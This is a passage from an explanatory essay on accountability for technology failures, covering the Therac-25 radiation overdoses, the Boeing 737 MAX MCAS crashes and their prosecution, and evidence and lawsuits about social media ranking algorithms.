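4. The first part finishes without having seen the correction. It checks only whether the cursor has reached the bottom of the screen at some point, which it has, and goes ahead with the X-ray settings.
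5. The screen shows an electron treatment and "beam ready". The operator turns on the beam, which now has the current for X-rays but no target or filter in front of it.

An inexperienced operator would probably have typed too slowly to trigger the fault. Most treatments used X-rays, so operators often typed "x" by habit, and the Tyler operator had become quick at correcting the mistake.

### A counter that returned to zero

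The second Yakima overdose had a different cause. The operator had used the turntable's mirror position to line up the patient and then needed to press "set" to move the turntable back for treatment. While the machine waited, a setup routine ran several hundred times and added 1 to a variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if that variable was not zero.

The variable occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only numbers from 0 to 255. It therefore returned to 0 on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, the beam could come on with the mirror still in its path. The patient should have received 86 rads in total and may have received between 8,000 and 10,000.

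AECL repaired this by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding 1 to it. Edward Miller of the FDA thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident. If so, AECL's redesign of the switches had not solved the problem.

### Probabilities without a basis

AECL's first safety analysis, in March 1983, was a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. AECL reasoned that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the analysis. It assumed that the computer could go wrong only through faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. On that basis it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and the probability of it selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but it did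 not justify either number.

Such figures can make sense for a switch, because engineers can count how often switches break. A software fault is present in every copy of the program, regardless of wear, and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Once Hager had practiced the typing, he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. A useful estimate would have started with how often operators corrected a mistake within eight seconds.

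Testing could not have supported the numbers either. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, only that failures came less often than about once every 900 hours, assuming a steady average rate.

After the accidents, AECL produced a second analysis, which did include software. It gave every kind of software failure the same rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour. At that rate, 11 machines each running 2,000 hours a year would together have about two failures of each kind a year. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same probability. But AECL no longer relied on the number alone. Where an outside reviewer could not be confident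 in the code, the company added safeguards that worked without the computer.

### What AECL could have foreseen

The two bugs were hard to foresee. Miller pointed out that both required the operator to act within a very narrow time window, and that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. A careful reviewer might still have spotted the danger in the code, because the program let several tasks change the same memory without properly coordinating them.

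Software errors in general were easier to foresee. In 1979, American medical physicists had set up a group to study computer problems in radiation therapy. AECL had learned of trouble with the "cursor up" key at two clinics in early 1985 and again that summer, and each time thought it had fixed the problem. Nobody knows whether this was related to the Tyler fault. The company also knew how to protect patients from faulty software, since it had sold a machine with independent safeguards.

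The Therac-20 had the same bug, but those safeguards made it only a nuisance. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist there, Frank Borger, traced the blown fuses to the bug. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off.

AECL's best defense is that other companies were also replacing hardware safeguards with software, and that few people then knew how to analyze software for safety. This defense appeals to industry custom, but it does not explain why AECL, which could not predict its program's faults, relied on the program alone to stop them.

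The defense is even weaker after Hamilton. In September 1985 a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position. In November the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to install one and to make dose-rate malfunctions stop treatment completely. AECL did neither, and only reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

The device would probably have prevented the last Yakima overdose, in which the turntable was in the wrong position. It might not have saved the Tyler patients, because their turntable was correctly set for electrons but the beam was too strong. Protecting them would have required a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, which AECL added only after the accidents.

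### Recall and settlement

The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries from medical devices, but hospitals did not have to until Congress changed the law in 1990. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics program, the FDA also restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

AECL's first remedy, in April 1986, was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open, without explaining why. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and on May 2 it declared the machine defective. AECL and the FDA then spent more than a year on a repair plan, which AECL revised five times. Hospitals kept using the Therac-25 in the meantime, and AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes already planned after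 the Tyler overdoses would have prevented the 1987 overdose.

In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatments, and the advice stayed in force until August. The repairs included the single-pulse circuit and an independent check on the turntable. An FDA official had written that he was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous "glitches", so the agency insisted on safeguards that would work even if the software still had them.

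The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court decided whether AECL had been at fault. One case settled before the lawyers could question the programmer, who had left the company in 1986. In 1999, Turner and Richardson still wrote in *Software Defect Classes and No-fault Liability* that strict product liability had "yet to be applied to software products". Because the Therac-25 was a physical machine as well as software, its victims should have had an easier time arguing that strict liability applied.

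### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers make it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm. She identified four barriers, which she and her coauthors revisit in a later paper, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022):

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who caused the harm.
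- Bugs: developers treat errors as a natural hazard of programming that nobody can help.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for a responsible person.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim the rights to their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

The Therac-25 fits parts of this account well. AECL had reused code from a machine it developed with a French company, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that some of those routines were in the Therac-25. AECL also refused to show users the source code while assuring them the program was safe.

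Leveson and Turner argue that most accidents with complex technology result from a combination of organizational and technical causes. Removing one culprit or fixing one bug leaves the other causes in place, because "there will always be another bug". On this view, accidents normally involve many people's actions, and searching for one guilty person could distract from preventing the next accident.

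This is good advice for engineers, but it doesn't show that responsibility was too widely spread to assign. AECL chose to drop the interlocks, and it was the one organization that all the hospitals reported to. It could have been answerable for that choice and for its response to the reports, even if its programmer was not to blame for a bug. Nissenbaum's second barrier can also weaken. Cooper and colleagues note that better tools and changing norms can turn an "inevitable" bug into a negligent one.

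Engineers have been slow to learn the lesson about independent safeguards. In November 2017, thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software was still often replacing hardware backups in medical devices, nuclear plants and aircraft. Less than a year later, flight software contributed to the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

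## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2011–2026: flight software that pilots were not told about

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, flight software called MCAS responded to a single faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Its engineers had discussed most parts of the MCAS problem years before the crashes, whereas AECL had left software errors out of its first safety analysis of the Therac-25.

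### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and did not think it had time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, a 1960s design. The 737 sits low, partly because ground crews of that period often loaded bags by hand. The engines on the previous model cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with at least 29 on the Boeing 757. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines farther forward and higher, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

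The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift. With the nose already high, thrust from the new engines tended to push it higher still. In one steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled back on it, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked as follows:

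1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack. The aircraft had one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights.
2. If the reading passed a certain threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. This pushed the nose down.
3. If the reading stayed too high, MCAS could do the same again.
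4. Pilots could stop it with two switches that cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, but they then had to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down again and again in normal flight.

### One sensor and four times the movement

Boeing originally meant MCAS to act only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline pilots rarely encounter, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On March 30, 2016, managers approved a version that worked at those speeds and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing had already analyzed what would happen if parts of the system failed, and it did not repeat the analysis.

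Aircraft designers normally add more backup for failures with worse consequences. In its hazard assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct an unwanted activation of the software, so it did not rate the failure as serious enough to require a second sensor.

The sensor was a poor part to rely on because it sticks out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit it. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing also knew how to build a safer version of MCAS, just as AECL had known how to build a machine with independent safeguards. On Boeing's KC-46 military tanker, MCAS used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off when the pilots pulled back on the controls. Every 737 MAX already carried a second sensor, so in Learned Hand's terms the burden of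 comparing the two sensors' readings was small.

### Four seconds to react

Boeing assumed that an unwanted activation of the software would look to pilots like a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault in which the motor keeps driving the stabilizer in one direction. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognize this and respond within three or four seconds. An international panel of regulators later looked for studies supporting the guidance and found none.

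A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake and triggers warnings about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all of these at once. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response were "incorrect", as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

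Boeing had evidence of this from its own simulator. In 2012, two of its test pilots tried to recover from an unwanted activation during a steep turn. One reacted in about four seconds with help from a colleague. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", which in aviation normally means the loss of the aircraft. An engineer asked whether Boeing should design for that outcome, since some pilots might not recognize the problem quickly enough. Boeing staff repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the company could find no record that anyone had given them to the FAA.

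### Why the manuals did not mention it

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have added to the cost of the program. In notes from a 2013 meeting, employees warned that to "emphasize MCAS is a new function" could mean "greater certification and training impact", and they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. On March 30, 2016, about three hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

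Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, later told Congress that the manuals were meant to contain what pilots needed to fly, not system details. This is a sensible general policy, but a weak reason for omitting software that could move the tail without a command from the pilots. His explanation also does not match the reason in the 2013 notes.

Boeing's lawyers reply, correctly, that its staff told the FAA about MCAS many times and by name. But different people at the FAA learned different parts of the information. Courthouse News reports that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the redesign, while certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, several FAA engineers said they first got complete information about the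 system in January 2019, after the first crash.

### Two crashes and the months between them

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the two switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had needed the switches.

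The next day, the same aircraft left Jakarta as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing 189 people. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they saw Boeing as the catalyst but thought the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

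Boeing and the FAA soon suspected MCAS. In early November both told pilots to treat unexpected stabilizer movement as a runaway stabilizer, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from its draft and later explained that an unfamiliar term might confuse a crew in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for information. Most MAX pilots had not known until then that it existed. On November 27, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix might take about six weeks.

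In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years, or roughly one every two years, even with the new instructions to pilots. More than 2,900 people would die. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

This is less reckless than it sounds, because fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft were in service. If the risk was the same for every aircraft in every year, the estimate implied only a few percent chance of another crash before July. According to the news site HSToday, the Department of Transportation's inspector general later found, with some reservations, that the FAA's steps were in line with its usual process.

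But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. By December, two Lion Air crews had faced the fault; one had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. If the rate were one in ten, the expected number of crashes would be ten times as high. Boeing also had its 2012 simulator result, in which one of two pilots responded too slowly, and apparently still had not shared it.

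Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the crashes. On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other aviation authority had done so.

### What Boeing's engineers had foreseen

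| What went wrong | What Boeing's staff had discussed or seen | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor triggered MCAS | In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to this | Kept the single sensor |
| MCAS did not shut down when the sensor failed | In June 2016 an engineer asked what would happen | A colleague wrongly replied that it would shut down immediately |
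| MCAS activated repeatedly | In June 2016 it worked against a test pilot's adjustments, and an engineer wrote that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" | Saw no need for a redesign |
| Pilots did not correct it in time | In 2012 a test pilot took more than ten seconds | Recorded the result and relied on a faster response |
| Several alarms went off together | Boeing did not evaluate the combination | None |

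Nobody at Boeing appears to have foreseen the crashes, but they were foreseeable. The engineers seem to have missed only the effect of the combined alarms, which they could have discovered by simulating a faulty sensor.

Boeing's best defense is that its engineers and pilots considered repeated MCAS activations caused by a bad sensor and concluded that crews could manage them with familiar techniques. That could have been an honest mistake, but the company had a simulator result that should have made them doubt their conclusion, and the crews they were relying on did not know that MCAS existed.

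The people in charge did not know all the relevant facts either. Michael Teal, the MAX program's chief engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Constructive knowledge is useful here because it prevents a company from offering the excuse that the right person never read its files.

Boeing could also say that it had followed the rules. The FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS in early 2019 and found no violations. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, the committee's Republican leaders said that the FAA had followed its process, but that it and Boeing needed to reconsider their assumptions. HSToday reports that the inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but that the limitations of that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. These findings are good evidence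 that the rules were inadequate, but much weaker evidence that the design was reasonable.

### Why prosecutors charged deception

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, as the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts. The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement in which Boeing admitted responsibility and prosecutors promised to drop the charge if the company complied with the terms for three years. The agreement required Boeing to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million.

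Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the FAA, not with designing an unsafe aircraft. A bad design is not in itself a federal crime, and the FAA had approved this one. In a homicide case, prosecutors would have had to show that particular people had a guilty state of mind and connect it to deaths in two foreign countries. Deceiving a regulator is easier to prosecute because the conspiracy law covers obstructing a government agency by deceit, whether or not anyone dies. Federal officials had faced a similar problem with Massengill's elixir in 1937, when they could act against the product's label but not against the poison in it.

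According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in October 2022 that relatives of people who died were legally crime victims because the conspiracy had directly harmed them.

### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Forkner was the only person prosecutors put on trial over the MAX. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator, he messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017 he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from another training document. Prosecutors argued that he had hidden the change to protect Boeing's plan for cheap training. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud in less than two hours.

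The House investigators had also been unable to determine whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he wrote to the FAA in March 2016. Boeing had admitted that its employees deceived the FAA, but a jury then acquitted Forkner, the employee at the center of the case. A company can have good reasons to admit facts that prosecutors cannot prove against one person beyond reasonable doubt. As at the thalidomide trial in Alsdorf, describing what the company had done was much easier than convicting anyone for it.

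### From breach to dismissal

In May 2024 the Department of Justice said Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December. After Donald Trump returned to office, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. On May 29, 2025, it signed a non-prosecution agreement worth $1.1 billion. According to Insurance Journal, the total consisted of a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for a victims' fund, and $455 million for Boeing to spend on its own compliance, safety and quality programs.

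O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He wrote that the deal did not provide "the necessary accountability" to keep air travelers safe, but that he could not block it just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

Some of the families appealed. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had consulted them adequately about the 2025 deal. It held that their complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended it. The judges also said they had no power to review whether the dismissal was right. In May the court refused to rehear the case, as Curley reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

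### Settlements and jury awards

Boeing accepted civil liability for the Ethiopian crash in November 2021, and in return the families gave up punitive damages. Any trial would therefore decide only how much compensation each family should get. By the time the first trial opened in Chicago in November 2025, Boeing had settled more than 90 percent of the civil lawsuits over the two crashes. The jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant who died on the Ethiopian flight.

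Investors also recovered money. A lawsuit accusing Boeing's directors of neglecting safety settled for $237.5 million in 2021, and Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle regulators' charges that it had misled investors about the MAX.

### Was this accountability?

The Justice Department defended the 2025 deal by arguing that a jury might spare Boeing any further punishment, a realistic worry after Forkner's trial. *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reports that, according to the department, the families of 110 victims either supported settling the case or did not oppose the deal. Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the agreement.

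Nearly 100 families opposed the deal. Catherine Berthet, whose daughter died in Ethiopia, asked O'Connor not to let Boeing "buy its freedom". O'Connor had written in 2023 that the company's offense might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". The opponents have the better argument about deterrence. The fine was only about a fifth of the $1.1 billion, and Boeing may choose its own compliance consultant instead of answering to an independent monitor, even though it broke the previous agreement by neglecting compliance.

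Boeing compensated families far more quickly and fully than the makers of thalidomide or asbestos had. But because it admitted civil liability, no jury had to decide whether one sensor was enough. The Comet inquiry examined the aircraft's design and formally cleared its maker. Investigators found serious faults in the MAX's design, but the criminal case was about what two employees had told the FAA.

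## Social media ranking algorithms, 2018–2026

Boeing's engineers wrote the rules that determined when MCAS would move the tail of a 737 MAX. The developers of a social media feed choose a goal, such as getting people to comment, rather than writing a rule for each post. A trained model then learns from users' past behavior which posts will achieve that goal, so the feed can promote posts its developers did not expect.

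Critics blame these feeds for hatred and political division, and for depression, anxiety and compulsive use among teenagers. The evidence for these two kinds of harm differs greatly, and the largest American judgments of 2026 concerned young users.

### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens Facebook, the software gathers posts from friends, groups and pages, along with some from strangers. For each post, a model estimates the probability (p) that this particular user will like it, share it, comment on it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight (w) that the company's staff have chosen, and adds up the results:

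score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose a user could see three posts, and the company keeps the weight for a like at 1 but raises the weight for a reshare from 2 to 5 and for a long comment from 2 to 30.

| Post | Like | Reshare | Long comment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 30% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Wedding photo | 25% | 1% | 1% | 0.29 | 0.60 |
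| Angry post about immigration | 8% | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.23 |

The order reverses, although the posts and the predictions are the same. The company decided to reward comments, and people comment on things that make them angry, so the ranking promotes angry posts and posts about immigration even though nobody decided that it should.

Companies can choose other goals for their ranking algorithms. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness in New Mexico's case against Meta, testified that the company could ask users more often what they value, or measure a post's value over a longer period. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) also quotes his finding that Meta commonly ran very short experiments.

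### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" over news and videos that people watched passively. He said the change would be better for users' well-being. The company was also worried that users had been commenting and posting less.

The Wall Street Journal described the new weights in September 2021, using documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook then adjusted the score for how close the two people were.

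Facebook's own researchers soon wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that the new system rewarded attacks, so they were posting more of them. One Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent.

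Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting the angry-face emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse, The Washington Post reported. The company cut the emoji's weight in its ranking algorithm to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

The original decision may have been an honest mistake, though it was easy to guess that rewarding comments would reward arguments. In November 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterward that they don't like it. Staff later proposed removing the extra weight for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for political and health content in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change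 if it significantly reduced interactions.

Facebook replied, correctly, that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system. The documents show what the feed promoted and that managers knew about it, but not how much the feed changed what people believed or did.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalist monks had been spreading hatred of the Rohingya for years on Facebook, which for most internet users in Myanmar was the internet. In 2018 UN investigators called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

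Some people foresaw the harm in Myanmar and warned Facebook. The journalist Aela Callan discussed hate speech in the country with a senior Facebook executive in November 2013. In July 2014 two people died in riots in Mandalay after a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology center in Yangon, warned staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Yet Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese.

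In November 2018 Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its site to "foment division and incite offline violence" in Myanmar. It had already removed the country's commander-in-chief and other military figures from the site.

The ranking algorithm's share of the blame is harder to establish. The 2018 change cannot have caused the worst of the violence, which came before it. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that earlier versions of the feed also rewarded engagement and actively spread the hatred. That is plausible, but outsiders lack the data to measure the effect. The army's pages would have reached millions of followers even in a feed that showed the newest posts first. The shortage of Burmese-speaking reviewers is much better documented. Rohingya refugees sued Meta for more than $150 billion in 2021, but a federal court in California dismissed the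 case before a jury could consider what the company should have foreseen.

### Experiments on political division

Researchers can test a feed's effects by changing it for some users at random. The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, and teams of academics and Meta employees published the first results in July 2023.

In one experiment, with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual algorithm. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts but more political ones, and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Removing reshared posts from another group's Facebook feeds did not make that group less polarized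 either. In a third experiment, with 23,000 users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some users, again with no measurable effect on attitudes.

These are large, careful studies, and they count against the idea that the algorithm was making Americans more divided that autumn. But Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some of which reduced misinformation. For part of the study, the comparison group was therefore using an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. The experiments also lasted only three months, and changing one person's feed does not change what politicians and newspapers post for everyone else.

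Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In a study published in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension, which did not require the company's permission, to rerank the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved them down for some users and up for others. After ten days, seeing fewer of these posts had made people about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had made them about two points colder. The researchers compared this to roughly three years of change in how the American public feels about the opposing party.

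In February 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues published an experiment they had run on almost 5,000 American users of X over seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved toward conservative positions on some issues, such as the investigations of Donald Trump, but people who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after users turned it off. Neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party.

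These results conflict less than they seem to. Piccardi's team changed only the hostile posts, while a chronological feed changes the whole feed, and some of its effects may cancel each other out. Gauthier's results also suggest that switching off an algorithm is a poor way to measure the effects it has already had. But X in 2023 was a different platform from Facebook in 2020, and nobody has run the same experiment on both. As with leaded gasoline, small average effects across a huge population could matter a great deal without giving any one person grounds to sue.

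### What Meta knew about teenagers

Haugen's documents also included research on Instagram. An internal slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In a later presentation, researchers reported that 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

Meta objected that the Journal had left out context. The 32 percent referred only to girls who already had body-image problems, and some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers. On 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This is a fair correction to the headline figure, but the surveys recorded what teenagers believed about Instagram's effects, so they cannot prove it was harmless either.

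The New Mexico court later described further internal research. By 2018 a report had classed autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". In a 2020 presentation, staff drew on nearly 80 of the company's studies to explain that teenagers are very vulnerable to novelty and reward because their brains are still developing. In 2022 staff estimated that 18.3 percent of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

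### Does social media cause the harm?

Teenagers who use social media heavily are more likely to be depressed, but depression may also lead teenagers to use it more. Surveys taken at one point in time cannot easily distinguish these effects. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. The US Surgeon General warned the same year that nobody had shown social media was safe enough for children.

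Experiments give some support to the critics. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections and found that they became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations. But the participants were adults, and they knew they had left Facebook, which could have affected their answers.

Meta ran a similar study in 2020. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week said they were less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result, just as the asbestos companies had kept an inconclusive experiment out of print. Meta said the method was flawed because participants' expectations had influenced the results. That is a reasonable criticism, but a better response would have been to run an improved study.

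### The Los Angeles verdict

The first individual claim to reach a jury came from a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 or 11 (reports differ), and that compulsive use worsened her depression and body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent and YouTube for 30 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

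Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore attacked the platforms' design features, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, a strategy that plaintiffs also use against chatbot makers. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

Under California's standard jury instruction, a maker can be liable for negligent failure to warn if it "knew or reasonably should have known" that its product was likely to be dangerous, so plaintiffs don't have to prove actual knowledge. Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, report that the jury found that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when used by a minor, and failed to warn adequately. The jury also found that they had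 acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to award punitive damages. In California, malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety, which is closer to actual knowledge than to a failure to investigate.

Two jurors consistently sided with the companies, but California requires only nine of 12 to agree in a civil case.

### The companies' defense

Neither company relied mainly on the excuse that nobody could have known. They disputed that their products had caused the harm at all.

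Meta argued that Kaley's problems had other causes. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and the company said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. It called teenage mental health "profoundly complex" and said no one could link it to a single app. Both companies said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, and pointed to the tools they offer for limiting and supervising its use.

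YouTube also argued that it is a video service like television, not social media. Its records showed that Kaley's use had declined as she got older, and that she had watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling short videos, for an average of about one minute a day.

Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority. He asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience.

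The evidence about Kaley's home life was serious, but the jury only had to find that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not the sole cause. Her therapists' silence is weaker evidence, since they may not have asked about her phone. Doctors at first missed thalidomide's role partly because mothers did not mention taking a sleeping pill. YouTube's figure is a good answer to the claim about Shorts, but Shorts began in 2020, when Kaley was about 14, so the figure is weak evidence about her childhood. Zuckerberg's question is the least convincing part of the defense. He wrote in 2018 that people engage more with some content they say they dislike, and a compulsive user will keep returning to a product that makes her unhappy.

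In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed on July 13 (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The companies had objected throughout the trial that the evidence strayed into content protected by Section 230, so the higher courts may have to decide whether design and content are as easy to separate as Kuhl assumed in her instructions.

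### New Mexico's two rulings

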